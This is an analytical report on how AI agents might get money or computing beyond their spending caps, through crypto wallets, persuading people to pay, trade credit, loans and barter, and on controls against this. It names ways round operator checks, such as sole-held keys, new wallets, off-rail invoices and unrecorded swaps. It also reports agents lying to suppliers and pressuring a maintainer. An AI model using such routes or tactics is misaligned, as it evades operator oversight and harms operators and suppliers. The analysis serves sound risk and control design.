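In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde received a large gift that it could move without a person's approval. ForkLog (2026) reports that Nick Pash, the OpenAI employee who developed the agent, gave it a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and told it to turn this into $1 million.

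Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and assigned 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet, according to 24.KG's *Пользователь соцсетей попросил деньги у нейросети и получил $250 тысяч*, a report in Russian. An X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, saying a relative needed medical treatment. The agent meant to send roughly 50,000 LOBSTAR but sent all 50 million, which were worth about $250,000 at the time. It probably got the scale wrong, since 50,000 tokens would have been worth about $250.

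The operator gave the agent $50,000. Strangers sent it tokens worth about five times that on paper, and neither report says that the agent had asked for them. Anyone can send tokens to a public wallet address without the recipient's approval, so a limit based only on the wallet's balance would have risen with the gift. A $1,000 limit per payment would have blocked the agent's transfer if the software had valued the tokens correctly.

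### When the agent holds the keys

Anyone who has the private key (a secret number that authorises transfers) to a self-held cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) contrasts this with accounts tied to a verified human identity. A donor needs only the wallet's address, and the agent can use the money as soon as it arrives, without waiting for a platform to approve a withdrawal. It can also spend the money directly on computing power or access to models, since OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, accepts cryptocurrency. The paper also describes an agent that saves enough to rent more servers and start copies of itself, each with its own wallet. It argues that existing tools make this possible, but does not report an agent that has supported itself on donations.

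A person may still control a wallet that is in an agent's name. If the key is on a server the operator runs, the operator can usually copy it and move the money. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an attempt to prevent this with TEE_HEE, an agent designed to have sole control of its X account and to send and receive ether, a cryptocurrency. Its name refers to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read.

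*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that wallets automate payments but don't make agents autonomous, partly because administrators can still shut down the servers. A shutdown does stop the agent, but it doesn't recover the money. If the agent had the only copy of the wallet's key and that copy is lost in the shutdown, neither the donors nor the operator can recover the balance.

An agent can also create a new wallet by generating a key, without registering anywhere. Rules on the wallet its operator provided won't apply to the new one. Public blockchains such as Bitcoin and Solana record each transfer, so the operator can see gifts arrive and leave, but only if it knows the wallet's address. The record shows the sender's address but not necessarily the sender's identity.

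## Persuading people to pay

An agent can ask a person to buy something that would exceed its cap. The person pays with their own card or from their own budget, and the agent uses the purchase. Because the agent never receives money, it doesn't need a wallet or bank account, and it avoids the identity checks that keep agents from withdrawing money on fundraising sites.

Suppose an agent with a cap of $100 a month needs a data subscription that costs $200 a month. The easiest person to ask is its operator. If the operator buys the subscription on a company card and gives the agent the login, the capped rail records nothing, and the agent's uncapped value is $200. The operator could instead raise the cap to $200 and let the agent pay. The uncapped value would then be zero, but if the agent later cancelled the subscription, it would still have the higher cap to spend on something else.

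The agent could also ask one of the operator's colleagues or customers. A colleague may have a separate budget and may not know that the agent has a cap or that the operator has already refused. A customer might connect their own paid account at a model provider and so pay for the work the agent does for them. A stranger has no interest in the agent's task and needs some other reason to pay.

### When a request becomes manipulation

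An agent that asks its operator to pay for something is usually engaged in ordinary delegation. Stripe built its Link wallet around such requests. A person's approval only works as a control if the agent's explanation is honest, because the person may have little other information.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals and relies on facts and reasons that the other person can examine and reject. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

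By this definition, an agent can argue hard for a purchase without manipulating anyone. It can tell its operator that the free plan allows 1,000 queries, the job needs 4,000 and the deadline is tonight, as long as all of this is true. It is being manipulative if it invents the deadline, or if it asks a colleague to pay and hides the operator's refusal. An agent that miscounts the queries isn't manipulating anyone, but the payer loses just as much. So an operator should check whether the purchase is necessary, as well as whether the agent is honest.

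Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm even when it fails. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A lie that gets someone to buy a $49 plan would probably not cause significant harm.

The researchers also ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The model discussed public policy, finance or health with each participant while pursuing a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favoured one side. The researchers then tested whether participants would act on their views, including in a task that involved committing money.

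The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success. A filter that counts such techniques in an agent's messages might therefore be a poor guide to how much money the messages bring in.

### Giving up part of a bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, in its fourth study, with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. Each participant had a text conversation, typically for about ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, offered prizes to the best, and chose a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

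People who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more of their £1 bonus than a control group that had chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, or 14.7 pence more than those who talked to a canvasser. Claude's effect was more than three times as large as the canvassers', but this ratio is less certain than the difference because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

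An agent that had to pay people for their attention would lose money when the sums are this small. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of a person's time cost about £2, more than nine times what Claude added to the average gift.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the canvassers. This matters little for a single purchase, but more if an agent has to ask the same person again.

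In the same team's studies of political opinions, AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while elite debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models' advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The researchers didn't repeat this test with donations. They also found that participants largely couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that the two were about equally persuasive. If this is also true of purchases, an operator who approves them based on the agent's explanation may not notice when the explanation is wrong.

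### Petitions, donations and trust

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on 14,779 British adults. The researchers told several models to persuade people to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. Persuasion that hides its aim isn't rational persuasion under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, so the results may not show what an open request would achieve.

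Persuasion raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. It had less effect on donations. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation behind the petition an extra 8 pence, or 4.9 percentage points of their bonus.

The researchers randomly set the bonus at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4, which hints at how persuasion changes with the stakes. The models added 12 pence with the two larger bonuses and 8 pence on average overall. If the four groups were about the same size, the models must have added about 4 pence with the two smaller bonuses. Their effect was therefore about three times as large when the average bonus was four times as large. This is a rough estimate because the published figures are rounded to a penny, and it would be rash to extend it from £4 to £4,000.

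The petition experiments also suggest that changing people's opinions is a different task from getting them to act. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the effect on support for a petition barely correlated with the effect on signing it (*r* = 0.05). The correlation across eight persuasion strategies was also weak (*r* = 0.18). With so few data points, a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed. But giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

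Persuasion changed behaviour mainly among people who already supported the cause. If purchases work the same way, the operator is the person an agent is most likely to persuade to pay, because the operator already wants the job done.

Trust may also help an agent get money, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 participants each talked to one of eight charity agents, which were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants' trust in the agent, its perceived competence and their empathy in the situation all predicted their donations. But the agent's overall personality did not affect donations, and pessimistic agents tended to receive more even though people trusted them less. Trust may therefore not have caused the donations, since people who already intend to give may be more willing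 to trust whoever asks.

### MakeMePay

OpenAI used to run a test called MakeMePay to see whether its models could persuade someone to give up money. In the test, one model plays a con artist and tries to persuade a second model, which has $100, to donate some of it. *Make Me Pay* documents a version of the test for Inspect, AISI's testing software.

MakeMePay dates from when OpenAI treated persuasion as one of the main risks to check before a release. The *GPT-4.5 system card* rated that model's persuasion risk "medium", the highest level at which OpenAI's rules then allowed a release.

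Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried the MakeMePay scenario on people, with GPT-4o as the con artist. In the control group, which had only watched a video about the history of AI, 32.4% agreed to pay. The money was imaginary, although the researchers asked participants to treat it as real. A roughly 15-minute role-playing tutorial on how language models work cut the odds of persuasion by 42% across this scenario and two others.

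Fan and colleagues compare the 32.4% with a success rate of up to 57% in OpenAI's test, in which one model tries to con another. They associate the 57% with GPT-4o and conclude that tests between AIs may overstate how easily people give in. But Schmalbach's blog post about the system card, *GPT-4.5*, attributes the 57% to GPT-4.5 and gives GPT-4o only 1%. If Schmalbach is right, GPT-4o did far better against people than against another model, so tests between AIs may instead understate how easily people give in. Either way, the test is a poor guide to how people behave.

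In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the process it uses to prepare for severe risks from its models. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk.

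These policies can limit harm, but they don't measure a model's ability to get people to pay. Experiments with human participants measure this ability better than MakeMePay did, but they cost more. Google DeepMind, for example, used Akbulut and colleagues' method for the manipulation results in its Gemini 3 model card.

### When the payer is another agent

The payer can also be an agent with a budget. The stranger who asked Lobstar Wilde for money on X could equally have been another agent.

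*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) had 15 agents play 1,049 games. In each game, one agent asked for money for a cause, without threats, coercion or deception. The other had an imaginary $100 and was told to prioritise keeping as much of it as possible. The agents that asked got about a fifth of the money on average.

Every agent met every other both as the holder of the money and as the one asking for it, so the researchers could separate the influence of the two sides. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave away, and the asker's identity explained 2%. Five unusual agents widened this gap. Three gave away almost nothing, and the researchers had trained the other two to persuade. Without those five, the figures were 22% and 4%.

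The holder's first response often predicted the rest of the game. Agents that more often refused the opening request tended to lose less overall. When an agent's first gift was $5 or less, it went on to give away everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50.

An agent that is good at persuading others to pay may still be easy to persuade to give money away. Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the canvassers, was one of the stronger persuaders but gave away 30% of the money it held. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on persuasive conversations raised the share it gave away from 12% to 84%. If a firm trains a sales agent this way and also gives it a budget, the agent could be talked into giving that money away.

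The holders' instructions to keep the money may explain part of the result, because some models follow instructions more strictly than others. A real purchasing agent is told to buy useful things, so it may be less likely to refuse a plausible request.

The paying agent's cap still limits what it can lose. If an operator runs ten agents with caps of $100 each, an agent that persuades the other nine can direct up to $1,000 of spending, which is the most the operator's agents can spend in total. That limit doesn't apply when an agent persuades agents that belong to other operators, because each one adds its own cap to the total.

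### From £1 to larger purchases

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade, so the results measure ability. They can't show whether an agent short of resources would start asking people for money without being told to.

The stakes were also small, because nobody in the contest with the canvassers could give more than £1. Without the AI, AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, an average of £36.50. People may think much harder about a payment of that size, and may consult someone else before they spend £1,000.

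The £1 was a windfall, and giving up part of a bonus is probably easier than paying out of savings, so the experiments are a poor guide to what strangers would spend. They may be a better guide to what colleagues would spend from a company budget, which also isn't their own money.

Getting people into a conversation is another obstacle to applying these results to strangers. Unlike an operator, who already reads the agent's messages, strangers can ignore a message or close a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that platforms' identity checks may keep an AI from reaching the people it is trying to persuade.

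The charitable cause probably made a large difference. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the odds that a participant paid were 85% lower when the agent asked for money without a specific cause than when it asked on behalf of Save the Children. An agent asking a stranger to buy it computing power should expect a result closer to the one without a specific cause. An operator doesn't need a charitable reason to pay, because the purchase serves the operator's own project.

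Large payments are therefore more likely to come from operators and colleagues than from strangers. But the canvassing experiments paired strangers, and an operator who has worked with an agent for months may trust it more, or may have learned which of its requests to refuse.

Real payments provide some evidence about whether agents can persuade people to buy things for them. Donations to the AI Village's charities and to Truth Terminal are only indirect evidence, because the donors gave money and didn't buy anything for an agent. Stripe reports growth in agents' purchases through Link, which is more direct evidence because a person had to approve each purchase, but it doesn't show how often people refused.

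In AISI's test, Mythos 5 pressured the software maintainer, a stranger, without anyone telling it to. It was trying to get its code approved, but an agent could use the same tactic to get someone to buy it something.

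## Trade credit, invoices and postpaid accounts

An agent can get resources without persuading anyone to pay if the supplier delivers first and bills later. Businesses routinely buy this way using trade credit, usually on an invoice that gives the buyer 30 days to pay. Cloud and model providers often use postpaid accounts, which meter a customer's use through the month and charge for it at the end. If a customer on a fixed plan uses more than the plan includes, the provider may charge for the extra use, called overage, on the next bill.

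Trade credit, invoices and postpaid accounts all create a commitment, which is an obligation the buyer has taken on but not yet paid. The money counts toward a payment cap only when the buyer pays.

### From order to due date

Suppose an agent with a cap of $100 a month orders a dataset for $80 on 3 March.

| Date | Event | Amount owed | Payments counted by the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March | The supplier accepts the order | $80 | $0 |
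| 4 March | The supplier delivers the data | $80 | $0 |
| 5 March | The supplier sends an invoice payable in 30 days | $80 | $0 |
| 4 April | The operator pays through the capped rail | $0 | $80 |

The agent still has its full $100 to spend in March, so it can obtain $180 of goods that month. A card on file doesn't change this. Stripe's *Pay-as-you-go abuse evaluation* describes a billing cycle in which the customer saves a card and starts using the service, and the provider only later creates an invoice and tries to collect the money.

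If the operator pays through the capped rail, as in the table, credit only delays the payment. The agent has $20 left for April. An agent that orders $100 of goods every month on these terms will have received $1,200 of goods after a year and paid $1,100. The gap stays at one month's orders, so trade credit adds little over a year if the operator pays every bill.

If the operator's accounts department pays the invoice by bank transfer, the purchase bypasses the cap. The department has little reason to object, since the supplier is real and the data arrived. The payment appears in the company's accounts but not in the agent's payment record, so someone has to compare the two to notice the bypass.

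If nobody pays, the supplier bears the loss, even when no one has been dishonest. If the dataset had cost $250, the supplier could still have delivered it in March but would have failed to collect payment through the capped rail in April. A cap can therefore turn an ordinary purchase into an unpaid debt, unless the operator raises the cap or pays another way.

### How much a provider can lose

A provider's exposure is the amount a customer could owe before the provider bills them or cuts them off:

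exposure = rate of use × time until billing or cut-off.

An agent that uses $10 of computing an hour, day and night, on an account billed every 30 days owes $10 × 720 hours = $7,200 by the time it is billed, or 72 times a $100 cap. If the provider then gives the agent 30 days to pay and keeps supplying it in the meantime, the debt doubles to $14,400. These figures are at list prices, and the provider's own costs are probably lower.

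Billing sooner greatly reduces the provider's risk when an agent uses $10 an hour. If the provider charges the card whenever the bill reaches $200, and cuts the agent off an hour after a charge fails, it risks $210. For agents that run up charges much faster, the provider's reaction time matters more than the billing threshold. An agent that uses $10,000 an hour reaches $200 in 72 seconds, and every five minutes of delay after that costs the provider another $833.

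### Customers who never mean to pay

Stripe uses the terms "non-payment abuse" and "pay-as-you-go abuse" for customers running up bills they don't intend to pay. Sands told Every that customers often use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing in a month, a day or sometimes an hour. By the time a payment fails, the provider has already lost the money.

An unpaid bill of $10,000 is worth as much as 400 of the $25 trials that Sands described. But neither she nor Bakouch, who announced Stripe's tool against non-payment abuse, says how many customers leave bills unpaid, so non-payment may be much rarer than trial abuse. Hackaday lists postpaid accounts with unpaid bills as one source of the tokens that resellers sell cheaply. People run these schemes, and none of these sources describes an agent that decided by itself to leave a bill unpaid.

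Stripe's tool estimates whether a customer will pay their next invoice. It can't do this at signup, because the customer hasn't used anything yet, so Stripe recommends its check for free trial abuse at that stage. Once the customer has used the service, the provider sends Stripe the amount owed so far and receives a risk level. The provider can then issue an early invoice, ask for prepayment or pause the service.

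Stripe says the estimate is most accurate when this amount is close to the final bill, so the warning becomes more reliable as the loss grows. The tool also looks for customers who intend not to pay, but an operator with no history of abuse may also leave a bill unpaid if their agent gets stuck in a loop overnight or their cap blocks the charge.

### Who owes the money

An unpaid supplier can't collect from the agent itself. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, says that courts probably won't treat an AI system as a legal person, and will ask whether the person or company that deployed it authorised what it did.

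Under agency law, a buyer acting for someone else (the principal) has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever the buyer reasonably believes the request includes. By analogy, an operator who tells an AI agent to finish a market report tonight has probably authorised it to buy the data the report needs.

A buyer has apparent authority if the principal's own conduct leads a supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer may place the order. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this idea to a chatbot that gave a customer an unapproved discount. The chatbot's owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The article treats the case as fairly simple because of how the customer behaved, but raises the question of whether other customers could hold a business to what its official chatbot promises.

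Apparent authority matters here because suppliers can't see an agent's spending cap. If a company introduces an agent to a wholesaler as its buyer and gives it a company email address, the company may be bound by a $5,000 order, even if the agent's cap is $100. The wholesaler's case would be weaker if only the agent had said it could buy for the company.

An operator can also become liable by approving an unauthorised order afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises this possibility for purchasing agents. An operator who learns of an unauthorised database subscription and keeps using the database would probably have trouble refusing the bill. The article also suggests that a purchasing agent's supplier could count as the customer's legal agent and so share the liability.

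The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 allows programs to form contracts without human review. Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, that state's version of the rule, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions, and lets a program form one with a person. The rule leaves the terms to ordinary contract law and doesn't settle whether the operator authorised a particular order. According to Proskauer's *Contract law in the age of agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act, which applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically.

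The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that agents can probably make binding purchases for their users under the Act. The main exception is that individuals can cancel a mistaken transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. A company can't remove this right in its terms, so many shopping agents ask for confirmation or limit the size of a purchase. The exception protects individuals, so it probably doesn't help a company that deploys an agent. It is also of little use against a computing bill, because a person who has already benefited from a purchase can't cancel it this way.

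Operators are unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the software acted on its own behalf. Air Canada made this argument after its chatbot misinformed a customer, and lost. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* notes that the tribunal treated the chatbot as a tool that was part of the airline's website.

Liability does less to prevent bad orders from an AI agent than from a human buyer. A human who exceeds their authority may lose their job or have to pay the supplier personally, but an agent has no job or savings to lose. *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article, argues more generally that the usual ways to control human agents, incentives and monitoring, have limits when the agent is an AI. Developers influence what an agent buys, but Christina Lee argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing on them some of the duties that would protect users and suppliers (summarised in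 The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*).

Kubinec (2026) reports in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* that American Express has promised to cover the cost when agents make mistakes. That promise may not help with an invoice, though, because the buyer doesn't have to use a card.

### Agents that order stock

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small vending machine business in Anthropic's office, including buying the stock, under the name Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which said that it would go bankrupt if its money balance fell below $0. An unpaid invoice doesn't reduce a money balance, so under this rule a shop with $500 in cash and $800 of bills due next week is not bankrupt. Claudius was also told not to order much more stock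 than the machine could hold. This limited orders whether or not Claudius had paid for them yet, but only if the model obeyed.

Anthropic reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. For the second phase of the experiment, Anthropic gave it a web browser and software for tracking suppliers and orders, but still no way to pay, so that it would always check with a human first. Withholding payment access works if the seller wants money at checkout, but it wouldn't stop an agent from emailing an order to a wholesaler that sends an invoice later.

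Andon Labs later had an agent called Mona run a café in Stockholm, where it negotiated supplier contracts and managed purchasing, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Andon Labs had given Mona the job of buying stock, but Mona chose these items itself. The mistakes were cheap, but the suppliers had done nothing wrong, so they could still expect payment.

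Agents may also mislead suppliers to get better terms. PBS's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* reports that in an earlier vending machine simulation, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. A supplier that gave credit because of a lie might be able to undo the contract, but it couldn't recover computing time the agent had already used.

### Loans and credit lines for agents

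An agent can also borrow from a lender instead of a supplier. FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026) reports the company's claim that it made the world's first loan to an AI agent. The agent's operator passed an identity check, and the agent then applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received stablecoins in a wallet it controlled. The announcement doesn't state the size of the loan or who must repay it if the agent can't.

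Bank of Bots promises that an agent with its credit line "never goes offline because of money". An operator who relies on an empty wallet to stop a faulty agent might not want this.

t54's *Claw Credit* offers agents credit for services that charge through x402, the protocol for small stablecoin payments. The lender handles the payment to the provider and the agent owes the lender. Natural, a start-up, plans to let companies issue credit lines for agents in the last quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Natural Raises $30 Million to Build Payment Rails for AI Agents*. FinTech Global's *Natural lands $100m credit line for AI agent payments* reports that Natural has arranged to borrow up to $100 million to support its payments and credit business, though this doesn't show how much agents will borrow.

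Lenders will presumably set their own limits, but they base these on how much they expect to get back, which may be far more than the operator wants the agent to spend.

### Making customers pay sooner

Prepayment removes the provider's risk of not being paid, because the customer buys a balance and the service stops when it runs out. It also lets a payment cap work properly, since nothing is supplied before someone has paid for it. But ordinary customers need the money earlier. A firm that uses $3,000 of computing a month and has 30 days to pay after the month ends would pay about 60 days sooner if it had to pay at the start of the month. At 10% annual interest, that costs about $49 for each month's supply. The firm's work might also stop halfway through if the balance ran out overnight.

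Roberts describes an alternative, streaming payments, in which customers pay for AI services in stablecoins as they use them. If an agent uses $10 of computing an hour and pays every second, it never owes the provider more than about a third of a cent. Stripe is backing a blockchain called Tempo for streaming payments. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supports a version of x402 that lets an agent set a spending ceiling when the final price isn't known in advance.

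If providers required immediate payment, ordinary customers would need a funded wallet and couldn't check a bill before paying it. An agent could still buy on credit, because a service like Claw Credit can pay the provider immediately and let the agent repay it later.

A provider that wants to keep postpaid billing can limit how much each customer may owe. Schematic's *The perils of non-payment in usage-based billing* recommends sending an invoice whenever usage reaches a set amount, and ending access as soon as a payment fails. Ending access that quickly would be hard on an honest customer whose card has just expired. Low credit limits would also be hard on new customers with large jobs, who have no payment history to justify a higher limit. Credit limits add up across suppliers, as Stripe's per-provider caps do, so an agent with $500 of credit at each of ten suppliers can owe $5,000.

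### Counting orders against the cap

A payment cap limits an agent's authority to pay but not its authority to purchase. *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, advises companies to define the two separately. An operator can limit an agent's commitments this way without waiting for providers to change how they bill.

Many public bodies use encumbrance accounting to control purchases. When an office places an order, it immediately sets aside that part of its budget, long before the invoice arrives. Applied to an agent, the rule would be:

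available budget = cap − payments made − commitments outstanding.

Under a monthly cap of $100, the $80 order on 3 March would leave $20 for the rest of the month. The agent couldn't then place a $60 order, even though the operator hadn't paid for the first one yet. When the operator paid in April, the $80 would still count against March, so the agent would have its full $100 for April.

Metered services are harder to handle because the price isn't known when the agent starts. The operator has to reserve the most that a job could cost, then release what's left over. Stripe's *AI companies and usage-based billing* recommends reserving credit and automatically stopping agents caught in loops, both before the usage happens. If the operator reserves $50 for a job that turns out to cost $12, the other $38 can't be used until the job ends. An honest operator may therefore need a higher cap for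 the same work.

Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* describes a similar arrangement. A business approves a spending limit in advance, backed by a card, a stablecoin wallet or a credit facility. The agent gives providers digital vouchers as it uses their services, and the providers collect the money later. If each voucher counts against the limit when the agent issues it, the limit covers commitments as well as payments.

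All of this works only if the operator's software records every order, and an agent can order by email or through a web form. The operator could require the agent to use a single purchasing tool that checks the budget and issues an order number, and tell suppliers in writing that it won't pay for orders without one. The notice would also weaken a supplier's claim that the agent had apparent authority. Suppliers would have more paperwork, and small purchases would take longer. A supplier that the agent finds by itself may never see the notice, so the operator could still owe it money.

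## Barter and exchange in kind

An agent with little money and no credit may still be able to barter, or trade without money, if it has something a supplier wants. In return for what it needs, it can write code, share data, grant access to a system, recommend a product or hand over goods.

Suppose an agent has $40 left under its cap this month and needs $200 of server time, while a small hosting firm needs a program to move its customer records into a new database.

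1. The agent emails the firm and offers to write the program in return for server time.
2. The firm agrees to give it 100 hours on a server that normally rents for $2 an hour.
3. The agent writes the program and sends it over.
4. The firm tests the program and gives the agent a login that works for 100 hours.
5. The agent uses the server.

Neither the agent nor the firm has paid the other, so the agent's payment record shows no purchase and the firm's shows no sale. The emails, the program and the server's log record parts of the exchange, but an operator who checks only payments will miss it. The agent's uncapped value is $200.

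The operator still bears a cost. If the agent pays $30 through the capped rail for the model time to write the program, it has turned $30 of capped spending into $200 of server time.

### Direct swaps, points and exchanges

Some providers make standing offers to barter. In December 2024, OpenAI began giving organisations free model use if they shared their prompts and the models' answers. The allowance was up to 11 million tokens a day, 10 million of them on smaller models. OpenAI later dropped the programme's end date and promised 30 days' notice before closing it (*Good News! Extended*).

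The forum post *I don't see complimentary daily tokens* allows a rough estimate of what this is worth. The poster's account showed a charge of $0.36 and 491,345 tokens. If the charge covered all of those tokens, they cost about $0.73 per million, and the full allowance would be worth about $8 a day, or $240 a month. The true value could be very different because prices vary widely between models.

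According to OpenAI's help page, sharing is off by default and an account owner has to turn it on. An agent working under the owner's login might be able to turn it on itself. The operator would then be trading away its prompts, and perhaps its customers' information, without having agreed to.

Other platforms reward contributions with credits. Agent.ai, a marketplace for agents, gives them to users who complete a profile or refer new users, and running an agent generally uses one credit, according to *How Credits Work*. Nobody can buy or sell these credits, but a user who earns them through referrals is exchanging publicity for computing.

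EvoMap's credits are closer to money. EvoMap is a network where agents share instructions for carrying out tasks. They earn credits by publishing instructions or completing bounties, which are tasks with a reward attached. EvoMap's *Credits & Billing Explained* says that verified creators can withdraw some of their earnings as currency. Operators can limit what each agent spends on the platform, but this doesn't limit what it earns.

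In some exchanges, members supply one another and the organiser tracks their balances in the exchange's own unit. AI Horde, a volunteer network for running AI models, uses a unit called kudos. A volunteer earns kudos when their computer answers a request, and whoever sent the request loses the same number. The network's founder, dbzer0, explains in *The Kudos-based economy for the KoboldAI Horde* that balances can go below zero and that a member's balance sets their place in the queue. AI Horde's *Our Mission* says that nobody can buy or sell kudos.

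An agent that controls its operator's graphics card could earn kudos on AI Horde by answering other people's requests overnight, then spend them during the day. This would use the operator's electricity and wear the card. But the agent may not need to barter, since AI Horde also serves anonymous users, who make most of the requests it fulfils.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with a budget of $100. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

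Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but the employees exchanged goods from only one. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each.

Anthropic describes one deal without a price, in which an employee's agent offered someone a free day with her dog, but this was closer to a gift than to barter. An agent looking for a bicycle came closer to bartering. It offered to add paintings and Halloween decorations to its payment, but ended up agreeing to pay $65. The agents had little reason to barter because they had $100 each. Running the same market without budgets would be a better test of whether agents barter.

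After the experiment, Anthropic gave each employee a gift card for $100, plus the value of what their agent had sold and minus the value of what it had bought. An agent that sold $150 of goods and bought $150 of other goods would leave its employee with a $100 card, the same as if it had not traded. If a platform settles only the difference between sales and purchases, a payment cap can miss most of the trade even when every item has a price in dollars.

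### Other evidence of agents trading

In Project Deal, people had set the agents up to trade. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents would start to trade without instructions on how to deal with one another. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents, for up to 25 days. The agents used energy every day and with every call to the model, and in most worlds an agent that ran out was eliminated. Agents could earn more energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three puzzles were available each day. In most worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles.

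Some candidates offered puzzles in exchange for votes. The researchers counted eight completed exchanges across the 24 worlds, in which the candidate asked for the vote, received it, won and then assigned the promised puzzle. In total, the agents promised puzzles 54 times and kept 15 of those promises. The researchers found only two clear breaches, partly because candidates who lost had no puzzles to give.

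The agents came up with these exchanges themselves, but the researchers had built a world with elections and scarce work, where a vote was one of the few things an agent could offer. The agents made only eight such exchanges in 24 worlds, and more often gave or lent each other energy.

In *Behind EvoMap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected data on 128,054 agents and about 1.6 million published items on EvoMap, a working platform, over 47 days in February and March 2026. EvoMap's filter approved 75% of the items, which earned their publishers credits, but agents never used 98% of them. The most active tenth of agents published 82% of the approved items, and a tenth of agents earned 74% of the credits for completing bounties.

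Ye and colleagues suggest that agents mass-produce items to collect credits. Agents publish only when sharing is enabled, and the study doesn't establish what their operators told them to do, so people may have directed much of this activity.

There is therefore little evidence that agents barter for resources. There appears to be no published case of an agent outside an experiment trading its work for computing power on its own initiative. Some developers expect demand for barter between agents, but ClawBarter, a network where agents can swap tools, had two followers in Product Hunt's *ClawBarter* listing.

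### Finding a partner

A direct swap requires each side to want what the other has, which economists call a coincidence of wants. Suppose 12 agents each hold a different good, and each wants one of the other 11 at random. If agent A wants agent B's good, there is only a 1 in 11 chance that B wants A's good. Otherwise, the agents have to arrange a chain of trades.

Imas and Krishnan gave language-model agents a barter task. Pairs of agents managed it, but in groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half of the attempted trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs (written promises to pay later) didn't help much either, and the agents never began to use the IOUs as money. When the researchers added an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted, but this result probably wouldn't carry over to a real market because the setup was very simple and the exchange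 worked without friction.

An agent that can write code has an advantage over one that has only a single good to trade, because many firms need code. But a hosting firm can usually get the same code by paying for a model itself, perhaps for the same $30 the agent spent. The firm has more reason to trade for something it can't buy elsewhere, such as private data or access to a particular company's customers, and these usually belong to the agent's operator.

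### Paying with the operator's property

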